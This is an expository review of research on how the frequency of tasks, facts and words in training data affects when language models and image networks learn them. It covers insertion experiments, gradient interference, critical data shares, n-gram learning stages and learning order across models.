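Larger models learn everything faster, so a small model that is behind on a rare task might be behind in general. To check this, Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. With 10 to 100 examples of the task per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. A small model needed more training to reach a given loss on web text, but once it did, its loss on the task was about the same as a large model's.

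At one example per batch, the task-loss curves separated. The smaller models at first improved along with the larger ones, then levelled off one after another, each at a different task loss, while their loss on ordinary text kept falling. The larger models kept improving on the task. They also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation, so training the smaller models for more steps would not have made them more compute-efficient than the larger ones.

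The team also found that the internal features for each task formed earlier in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. For the comparison task, the largest model arranges the 100 tokens in order along a single direction in its internal activity. When the researchers moved a token's representation along this direction, the model's answer changed as predicted in 96% of cases, so the model does use the ordering. For modular addition, the features were periodic patterns.

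### The same examples in bursts

Lowering a task's frequency gives the model fewer examples and puts more training steps between them. At one example per batch, the average gap is one step, and at one every hundred batches, it is a hundred steps. Between examples, the model trains on other text, which can undo its progress on the task.

To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues varied the gap between examples while keeping the total number the same. They inserted one example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but with long gaps the model ended with a higher loss on the task, as in the team's regression experiments with small networks.

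Forgetting is the natural explanation, but the optimiser could contribute. OLMo's training recipe uses AdamW, which moves a weight less if its gradient is intermittent. If the task's own examples dominate a weight's gradient, packing 100 examples into every hundredth batch moves the weight only about a tenth as far as spreading them evenly would. If ordinary text dominates the gradient, bursts do not have this effect. The near-identical results for short gaps suggest that the effect was small there, but the experiment does not rule it out for long gaps.

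Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training from saved OLMo checkpoints with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and inserted passages about invented people, places and events, such as a government of Mars. They inserted each passage up to ten times, 100 steps apart, and measured the probability of the correct answers at every step. This probability rose sharply after each appearance and then declined until the next. The model learned a passage only because each rise was larger than the decline that followed.

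The decline followed a power law in the number of steps, fast at first and then slower. If a fact is so rare that each gain disappears before the next appearance, the gains never add up. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why language models are poor at rare facts. Each appearance helped the 7-billion-weight model more than the smaller one, but training a model on more text beforehand did not increase its gain per appearance. Larger batches slowed forgetting. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model lost them faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level.

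Corpus size matters for the same reason. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times. For the same number of appearances, models memorised a text less well in the larger corpus. This does not fit the Quantization Model, in which a skill is learned after a fixed number of examples, though memorising a passage may follow different rules from learning a skill. The result is still a reason to express frequency as a share of the corpus as well as a count. In further runs, models sometimes forgot texts that appeared only early in training.

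*When to Review* (2026) compares two training schedules that devoted the same total share of a model's further training to old material. Retention of that material was 23.8 percentage points higher under one schedule than the other. This is a second, looser matched-frequency test, because one schedule chose old examples uniformly while the other chose them according to a review plan, so individual examples could differ in how often they appeared as well as when.

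### Measured interference between gradients

If training on ordinary text makes a model forget a rare task, the two should compete for the same weights. Huang and colleagues looked for this competition in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion weights that received 100 comparison examples every 100 steps. They examined neurons in the first layer, where changes affected the answers most, and kept those with the largest gradients. At each step, they averaged the gradient over all 10,000 comparison examples to find the direction in which training on the task would move those weights, which they call the task direction.

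They then split each training batch's gradient into the part from the inserted examples and the part from all other text, and measured the cosine between each part and the task direction.

| Model | Whole batch, at steps with inserted examples | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Fluctuates widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, ordinary text hardly pushed the task's neurons along the task direction. When inserted examples arrived, the batch gradient turned slightly towards that direction, with a cosine of 0.08, and between insertions the cosine returned to near zero. That is a small value, but the inserted examples were only a few tokens at the start of about a tenth of the sequences. In the 20M model, ordinary text alone produced cosines that large, so the researchers conclude that most of the apparent agreement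 with the task came from chance collisions.

Geometry explains part of the difference. The cosine between two random lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n in size. Each neuron has 192 incoming weights in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model, so for the same number of neurons, chance overlaps should be about three times as large in the smaller model. This fits the team's view that width itself reduces interference.

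The measurements show that the small model's weights serve both purposes, but they do not show directly that ordinary text undoes progress on the task. To a first-order approximation, a positive cosine means that a step on ordinary text also lowers the task's loss, and the average cosine in the 20M model was positive. Any harm would have to come from the large swings around that average, or from steps too large for the approximation to hold. A more direct test would add up the effect of every ordinary update on the task's loss between two insertions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about fine-tuning, that a model needs enough spare capacity to learn new material without forgetting the old, though most of its models had at most 46 million weights.

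Huang and colleagues describe their language-model results as supporting evidence for the utility theory they developed on simpler networks. They varied only frequency in the language models because they saw no good way to define the complexity of a natural task. They inserted only two tasks, both in an artificial three-token format, at rates similar to those of tasks that OLMo models learn. The results could differ at more extreme rates, in models with more than 4 billion weights, or with much longer training. They also give interference as one reason larger models learn more, along with larger models being able to represent more functions and using data more efficiently.

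### Facts below a critical share

Each inserted task follows one rule, so every example helps a model with the task's other examples. Facts about unrelated people share no such rule, so a model must store each one separately. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with short biographies that gave invented people's birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. They trained Pythia models and tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

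A model with 70 million weights was trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training mixture, the model could recall almost none of the facts. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people and a model of 410 million weights, recall was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and about 80% when they made up 40%.

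These shares are much larger than the rates in the OLMo experiments, but each is spread across a whole population. At a share of 30%, each person's biography appeared about once per 100 million tokens. The lowest rate for the comparison task was one example per 42 million tokens or so, and all of those examples taught the same rule. By the gradient argument, facts with no rule in common should need a much larger total share.

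Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-weight run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, but the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. They also measured how many steps the model needed to reach a fixed accuracy at different shares. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the number of steps grew in proportion to one over the share, as the simplest solvable models predict. Below 40%, it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted, and more than twice as many as an exponential curve predicted.

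The researchers explain the threshold by treating a model as a store of limited capacity. Suppose that ordinary text has a loss of C + A × M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity in bits and C, A and α are constants. One extra bit spent on ordinary text then lowers the loss by about

αA × M^(−α−1)

One bit spent on a fact that occurs at frequency f lowers the loss by f. When the biographies are a small part of the mixture, the fact is therefore worth storing only if

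f > αA × M^(−α−1)

If all the biographies are equally frequent, they become worth storing at the same point, which explains the sudden change. As a model grows, each extra bit of capacity used for ordinary text helps less, so the frequency threshold for storing facts falls. On web text, the team estimated α at 0.283, so a model ten times larger should learn facts about 19 times rarer.

To test this prediction, they divided 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared in the training data at different frequencies, and found the frequency at which recall fell below 80% in models of several sizes. This threshold fell with model size M as M^(−1.152), close to the predicted M^(−1.283). At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

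The theory also predicts that a model can learn more from fewer biographies. If some people are discarded while biographies keep the same total share of the training data, each remaining person appears more often. A 410-million-weight model had learned almost none of 1.28 million people. Keeping only a quarter of them raised recall over the full set to 23.5%, so the model knew nearly everyone it still trained on. Keeping 56.25% raised recall to 39.8%. With 62.5% kept, recall was again near zero, although each person appeared only a tenth less often than with 56.25% kept.

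As with carries in addition, whether frequency explains this result depends on what counts as a sub-task. Frequency explains it well if each person is a separate sub-task, but cannot explain it if the sub-task is "recalling biographies", whose frequency never changed.

Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for a simple procedure, calculating the slope between two points. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of the calculation, using new random coordinates each time. As this collection's share of the training data rose, small models again went from almost no correct answers to many. The researchers expect thresholds to be harder to see in real collections such as Wikipedia, which mix facts and ideas of very different difficulty, each with its own critical frequency. Their theory describes a fully trained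 model, so it predicts which facts a model will eventually learn but not when.

### Uneven frequency and the plateau

In the biography experiments, common facts take capacity from rare ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that common facts can also help. They trained a model of 44 million weights only on invented biographies, so their results concern the balance between facts, not competition with other material such as web text.

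The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each answer is overall, such as how often each city occurs as a birthplace. Its performance then plateaued at a level no better than that of an ideal guesser who knows nothing about any individual. Finally, it began to recall facts about particular people. When each person appeared equally often, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

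During the plateau, the model was learning to use a person's name when predicting an attribute. The researchers showed this by saving one model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, at different stages of training and imposing them on a second model as it trained from scratch. With patterns saved after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because they directed attention to the type of attribute and away from the name.

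The model uses this machinery for everyone, so seeing a few people very often can help it build the machinery sooner. Zucchet and colleagues made the kth most common person appear in proportion to 1/k^α, where α is a new constant that is 0 when everyone is equally frequent. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. More extreme imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

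After the plateau, an uneven distribution hurts, because the people who appear least often take longest to learn and every person counts equally in the final score. The best fixed distribution therefore depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. With many people or little training time, the model learned more overall from an uneven distribution than from an even one. Training first on a small subset of people and then on everyone equally worked even better.

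How soon a model learns a rare fact thus depends on the frequencies of other facts as well as its own. A model could learn about someone who appears in 0.01% of biographies sooner in a population with a few celebrities than in one where everyone is equally rare, because it can practise the shared part of the task on the celebrities' biographies. The simpler sub-tasks in the composite parity experiment helped in a similar way.

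### Two kinds of frequency in one task

In comparison questions about real countries, the task and each country's name both have their own frequency in the training data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied these two frequencies separately. They trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text and inserted statements about which of two countries is larger. These statements made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the data.

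At each checkpoint, the researchers tested which simple rule best predicted the model's answers. In all four conditions, the model at first tended to choose the country it had seen more often. This tendency peaked at step 200 and faded by about step 1,000. With 0% or 0.01% task data, the model then chose by position, for example always naming the first country, and never learned to compare areas. With 0.1%, it went through a shorter phase of choosing by position and began to use the real areas at about step 2,500. With 1%, it skipped that phase and began to use the areas within the first 1,000 steps.

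Raising the task's frequency therefore made the model learn it earlier, and below some rate between 0.01% and 0.1% the model did not learn it in the time available. But the early preference for familiar countries did not depend on the task's frequency. It weakened when the team selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, and almost disappeared when the team also balanced the inserted statements. The model also learned the correct method earliest when both were balanced.

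Imbalance affects the two tasks differently, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding that it shortens the plateau. In the biography task, people who appear often help the model learn a mechanism that it needs for everyone. In the country task, uneven mentions also provide a shortcut, since larger countries tend to appear more often in text. Even late in training, the model was more accurate when the correct answer was the more familiar country. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the mentions of countries requires choosing different documents, which may also change the topics and style. They used only comparison tasks, so other tasks may not pass through the same phases.

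### When a higher rate gives worse results

More frequent insertion can speed up learning but still leave a model worse at applying what it has learned. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia text, replacing 0%, 5%, 15% or 30% of the training sequences with sentences that test whether the model can pick the right name. Each sentence names two people, names one of them again as the giver of an object, and stops just before the receiver's name. The correct continuation is the name that has appeared only once. The last column is calculated from the batch size, the length of training and the pool of 4,000 prepared sequences.

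| Share of sequences | Final accuracy, names from training | Final accuracy, new names | Average appearances of each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 28% | 0 |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 16 |
| 15% | 100% | 91% | 48 |
| 30% | 100% | 76% | 96 |

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%. At insertion rates of 5% and 15%, accuracy on new names fell below 50% and then recovered. The 30% model was already above 50% at the first test after training began, but its final accuracy was lower. It was the first to learn the task by an early threshold, but it never reached 90% accuracy on new names.

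Repetition is a likely cause, since the higher rate reused the same sequences more often and gave the model more chances to memorise them. The experiment changed frequency and repetition together, so it cannot separate their effects. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports a similar reversal for facts inserted between 10 and 10,000 times into 58 billion tokens. Beyond a certain number of insertions, models recalled the facts less well, and larger models reached that point after fewer insertions. In both cases, increasing a sub-task's share by repeating a limited set of examples had a different effect from adding new ones, as Gu and colleagues did with their slope problems.

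## Observations of networks trained on natural data

In the insertion experiments, researchers chose how often each task appeared in the training data. Nobody sets these frequencies in natural data such as books, web pages or photographs, so researchers can only save checkpoints and record when the network learns each sub-task. These observations can establish that an order exists and is stable across random seeds, architectures and data sets. They can also cover thousands of sub-tasks, whereas Huang and colleagues inserted two.

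Observation alone can't establish what causes the order. A language model learns to copy a word long before it learns three-step arithmetic, but copying is probably more common and certainly easier. Statistical adjustment can separate frequency from other properties that a researcher has measured. Difficulty is hard to adjust for because its most natural measure is how quickly networks learn a sub-task, and that is what the researcher is trying to explain.

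### When language models learn words

Words are the most favourable case for the frequency explanation because a computer can count them exactly. Chang and Bergen studied when language models learn 611 words from a checklist used to track children's vocabularies. They trained two transformers and two LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time) on books and Wikipedia, and measured each word's average surprisal at about 200 points in training to estimate when each model learned it. Word frequency explained over 90% of the variation in when the models learned the words, but only about 1% of the variation in when children did.

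The first words the models learned were all among the most frequent 3% and included "a", "the" and "and". The last were all among the least frequent 15% and included "giraffe" and "popsicle". Children start with words such as "mommy", "ball" and "woof", so the order depends on more than the words themselves. Children can see and touch what a word refers to, while the models learned only from text.

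Adding sentence length, word length, concreteness and part of speech raised the explained variation only slightly, to between 92% and 95%. After adjustment for frequency, most of the four models learned words from longer sentences later, and all of them learned longer words earlier. Chang and Bergen suspect that short words are harder because they tend to have more meanings. Such differences in difficulty are probably small compared with differences in frequency, where one word can be thousands of times as common as another.

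The link is weaker for individual occurrences of a word. Chang and Tu, again with Bergen, trained a 124-million-weight model five times and followed a million tokens, each in its own context. Token frequency explained 76% of the variation in acquisition time, and adding five other properties raised this to 78%. Acquisition times correlated at 0.84 between single runs, and the team averaged them over all five, so chance differences between runs probably account for only a small part of the remaining 22%.

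One of the five properties, how well the four preceding tokens predict the next one, is a reasonable proxy for difficulty. Frequency predicted acquisition time, and this property added only 0.1 percentage points to the explained variation. For the model's final surprisal, it added 32.5 points, more than the 26.8 that frequency explained.

### From single words to longer sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. The simplest, the unigram model, uses no context and assigns each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses one preceding word.

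As they train, language models resemble n-gram models of increasing length. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and Tu's models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model at about step 1,000, and later to those of bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

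In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested the progression with artificial text. They generated sequences from the unigram or bigram counts of the Pythia models' training data and measured the models' loss on these sequences at successive checkpoints. Loss on the unigram text reached its low point before loss on the bigram text, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000 as the models learned other patterns. In the larger models they later fell again, probably because these models had learned to infer the statistics of an unfamiliar text from its earlier tokens.

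The widest survey, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 checkpoints. The models were transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, each trained on one of two corpora. Every kind of model passed through the n-gram stages in the same order.

The team also tried to reproduce each model's word probabilities with a linear formula that combined the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the height of the unigram stage, the formula explained 86% to 98% of the variation. In the next stage, the weight on frequency fell and the weight on the previous four words rose, until both levelled off. Larger models moved further away from word frequency than smaller ones did.

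The number of training examples alone did not determine when each stage began. The models trained on one corpus processed about half a million tokens per step, and the Pythia models, trained on the other, processed about two million. If a stage began after a fixed number of tokens, the Pythia models would have reached it in a quarter of the steps, but they generally needed more steps than the other models. The corpora and training settings also differed, so this comparison can't show why the Pythia models needed more.

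Frequency predicts the order of the stages. A pair of words can't occur more often than either of its members, so the average pair is rarer than the average word, and longer sequences are rarer still. But longer sequences are also harder to use. To match word frequencies, a model only has to adjust its output the same way at every position, but to predict bigrams, it must connect each word to the one before.

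Frequency also plays a part in one theory based on complexity. Belrose, Pope and colleagues write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data. They expect the simplest statistics to dominate early training, partly because the more complex ones are smaller. They also prove that for text these statistics are n-gram frequencies, so a smaller statistic means a rarer sequence. They present the argument about training order as an intuition.

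How much frequency explains again depends on what counts as a sub-task. If each word and each word pair is a sub-task, frequency predicts that a model learns most words before most pairs. But nearly every token in the training text trains both "use word frequencies" and "use the previous word", so if those are the sub-tasks, frequency doesn't predict which comes first. Comparing common pairs with rare words would help decide between these views. "Of the" is far more common than "giraffe", so on the first view a model should learn to expect "the" after "of" before it learns how rare "giraffe" is.

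### Base rates that look like learning

The unigram stage suggests another explanation for the results of the word studies. A language model at this stage makes the same predictions whatever its input, like the classifier that answers "cat" to everything, so common words can look learned before the model can tell any two contexts apart.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* examines this phase. The optimal constant solution is the best output a network can give without using the input. The researchers trained linear and convolutional networks on eight inputs with hierarchical labels, some shared by many inputs and others by few. Early in training, the networks gave nearly the same output for all eight inputs, roughly the average of their labels. They therefore assigned the most widely shared labels to inputs that did not have them. People who learned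 a version of the task over three days made the same kind of error at first.

The gradient argument explains this phase. Many networks contain bias terms, which are adjustable numbers added to a signal regardless of the input. Every example contributes to the gradient of a bias, so in the one-weight model a bias behaves like a sub-task with a frequency of 1. If we ignore interactions between the weights, its error halves slightly sooner than the error of a sub-task with p = 0.9, and in a tenth of the time needed for a sub-task with p = 0.1.

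Networks can go through the phase even without bias terms. Convolutional networks that lacked them still drifted towards the average label when the inputs were ordinary images of digits, which resemble one another in many pixels. The drift disappeared when each class of digit was placed in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. Features shared across the inputs can evidently have the same effect as a bias term.

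Base rates could inflate the link between word frequency and acquisition time. Chang and Bergen count a word as acquired when the model's surprisal falls to a cutoff halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the model's best surprisal. For the word "for" in one of their models, these were 14.9 and 4.4 bits, so the cutoff was about 9.65 bits. A model that ignores context and predicts a word at its base rate p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, which is below the cutoff if the word is common enough. The table shows the result of applying the same cutoff to words of different frequencies.

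| Share of the text | Surprisal at base rate | Compared with guessing | Counts as learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | Better | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | Better | No, but close |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | Better | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | Worse | No |

A common word can therefore pass the cutoff before the model has used any context, while a very rare word moves away from it. Chang and Bergen saw the latter with "lollipop", whose surprisal rose above chance level before it fell. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the real cutoff differs from word to word and is easier to reach for words that stay hard to predict.

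Base rates probably don't produce the whole effect. Chang and Bergen repeated their analysis with cutoffs at every 10% of the way from guessing to the best score, and almost all the effects kept their direction. At the 90% cutoff, "for" would need a surprisal of about 5.5 bits, which base rates alone could produce only if "for" made up more than 2% of the text. This check supports the claim that models learn common words sooner, but doesn't show that frequency would still explain over 90% of the variation under a stricter cutoff. Frequency order also appears in the parity experiments, where base rates can't help because both answers are equally common.

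Relative cutoffs can also make words look learned early when the model never learns them. Chang and Tu found 122 tokens that were in both the 1% hardest to predict from the preceding four tokens and the 1% with the earliest acquisition times. For 89% of these tokens, the model reached its best surprisal in the first 1,000 steps and then got substantially worse. For 96%, it never improved on guessing by more than 5%. The tokens passed the cutoff early only because the model's best score was poor.

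*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) lists the first and last ten words that one model acquired according to seven measures. Common words such as "can", "this" and "have" dominate the early lists, but one measure places "the" among the last ten and another places "stairs" among the first ten. The tendency for common words to be learned early is more consistent across measures than the position of any single word.

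A fairer test of the frequency explanation would measure only how much a model improves on the unigram prediction for each word. Matching each word's base rate is a real effect of frequency, but a model can do this perfectly without having learned when to predict the word.

### Grammar

The same problem affects tests of grammar. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used a benchmark with 67 grammatical phenomena and 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one with an error, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

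The order in which models learned these phenomena was very stable. Four small transformers with different random seeds had almost the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses after 10,000 steps. A larger transformer learned faster, but at equal overall performance, the correlation between the two sizes' accuracies was above 0.9. Changing the training text had a larger effect than changing the seed, though this effect shrank as training continued.

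A unigram model, which uses only word frequencies and no grammar, got seven of the phenomena entirely right and eight entirely wrong. The two sentences in a pair differ so little that the one with the more common word often scores higher. In one phenomenon, always choosing "he" or "she" over "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score. The small transformers did well on this phenomenon early in training and then got worse, so their early success would have been poor evidence that they had learned the rule.

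Word frequency was not the only early influence. One transformer succeeded from the start on six of the eight phenomena that the unigram model handled well, but also on four of the eight that the unigram model got entirely wrong. On three of the other four, the transformer started at 0% and improved later. Choshen and colleagues conclude that the transformer's early preference for common words competes with information from the context.

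To find out what makes a phenomenon hard, the team compared the models' accuracy with sentence length, the depth of the grammatical structure and the accuracy of human judges. Length and depth predicted the models' accuracy poorly, and its correlation with human accuracy stayed below 0.5. The team did not check how often each construction occurs in the training text, so their results can't be used to separate frequency from difficulty. Phenomena that concern word forms improved together and reached a median accuracy of 85%. Examples of these phenomena are very common in English text, which would favour early learning, but the correct form also often depends on a nearby word, which makes it easier to predict.

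### Ninety-one tasks in public language models

Liu and colleagues studied 91 tasks that cover a much wider range of abilities. Their "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" is that models learn skills during pretraining in a stable order that reflects how complex skills build on simpler ones. They tested it on public models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training.

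The models first learned to copy text and to work out what simple pronouns refer to. Next came changing between capital and small letters, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks. When a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. If acquisition times followed a bell curve without ties, a correlation of 0.81 would mean that two models learned about one in five pairs of tasks in opposite orders.

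Under relative thresholds, the correlation between models averaged only about 0.5, and it was close to zero (0.08) for one pair, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and an OLMo model with 13 billion. The order in which the models become competent is therefore much more similar across models than the order in which they approach their own best scores.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each task comes up in the training text. The order they found fits the frequency explanation, since copying probably comes up more often than translation, and translation more often than three-step arithmetic, but it fits an explanation based on difficulty just as well.

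The two LLM360 models learned the tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, although one was trained mainly on ordinary language and the other on a mixture with much more computer code. Frequency alone could not explain this similarity if the tasks' relative frequencies were very different in the two mixtures. But the tasks may have a similar frequency ranking in both. Copying, for example, is common in prose, where names recur, and in code, where variables do.

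Even a large change in frequency might leave the order intact. Minniti and colleagues assume that learning time is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency. Under that assumption, if a model learns task A in a tenth of the time it takes to learn task B, another training mixture would reverse their order only if it raised B's frequency relative to A's more than tenfold. If the gaps in learning time are much larger than the differences in relative frequency between mixtures, the order will be stable whether frequency or difficulty produced the gaps.

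A more informative analysis would count how often each task appears in each training mixture and find pairs of tasks whose relative frequency is reversed between mixtures. Models trained on the different mixtures should learn those pairs in opposite orders if frequency sets the order, and in the same order if difficulty does. The analysis could start with the pairs that the two LLM360 models learn in different orders.

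Inversions could also provide evidence against the frequency explanation. In an inversion, a model learns a composite task before one of its components, even though a composite is never more frequent than its components. Liu and colleagues found 22 inversions. In three of them, the composite was learned before both components, and all three involve the task of giving the first letter. The example input for this task is a whole sentence when the task is tested alone, but a single word in the composites. The task may therefore have been harder alone than within the composites, so these three inversions are weak evidence.

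The 54 cases that followed the expected order are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include any ties and any composites that the model never learned. Most composites that required reversing a word stayed near 0% throughout training.

Predictions from other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model explained 68% to 84% of the variation in composite tasks' learning curves, depending on the model. Predictions from simple tasks alone had a higher average error in every model, so composites have something in common that their components lack. Tasks with similar internal activity may share weights. If they do, training on one would help with the other, as in the gradient argument. The method can't forecast the order before training, because it needs a model that already gets some examples of each task right.

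### Images

Image benchmarks often contain the same number of images in each class. In CIFAR-10, all ten classes are the same size, and each training image appears once in every pass through the data. Frequency therefore predicts no order among the classes or among single images, yet different networks learn the images in much the same order.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and six of DenseNet on ImageNet. They scored each photograph by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so photographs learned early scored highest. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet made almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

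The order did not depend on the particular training images either. Networks trained on different parts of a randomly split training set learned the same test images in almost the same order.

The shared order refutes the strong form of the frequency explanation if each image is a sub-task. It is compatible with frequency if the sub-tasks are visual patterns because, as Chatterjee and Zielinski argue, training on many other images helps a network learn an image with common patterns. Hacohen and colleagues leave open why some images are easier, but they found that the same image can be easy in one data set and hard in another. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the other images in the data set, as an explanation based on common patterns predicts.

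Another of their results supports simplicity as the explanation. They removed the nonlinear operations from a network and compared it with the original. The original first learned to classify roughly the same images as the linear version, then images that the linear version never learned. Images that a simple rule can classify therefore came first. Those images may also contain the most common patterns, so frequency could also explain the order.

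The shared order vanished or became much weaker in three artificial cases. In the first, the images were striped patches from 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. In the second, the networks separated points from two heavily overlapping clouds. The third used photographs of small mammals with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. With shuffled labels, no pattern connects images to labels, so neither common patterns nor simple rules can favour some images over others, and each network's starting weights and random batches decide the order. The striped patches are probably similar, because if all the images in a class are generated the same way, few are more typical or much simpler than the rest. These cases show that a shared order requires some structure in the data, but not whether commonness or simplicity is what matters.

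The team also trained AdaBoost, a different kind of learner, on CIFAR-10 to test whether the data alone determine the order. AdaBoost combines many simple classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Its order correlated with that of the neural networks at only 0.35, and at 0.05 when it worked from features that a trained network had extracted. Extra weight on misclassified examples counteracts the advantage of common patterns, so the frequency explanation predicts a different order. However, AdaBoost also builds its answers differently from a neural network, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these two differences.
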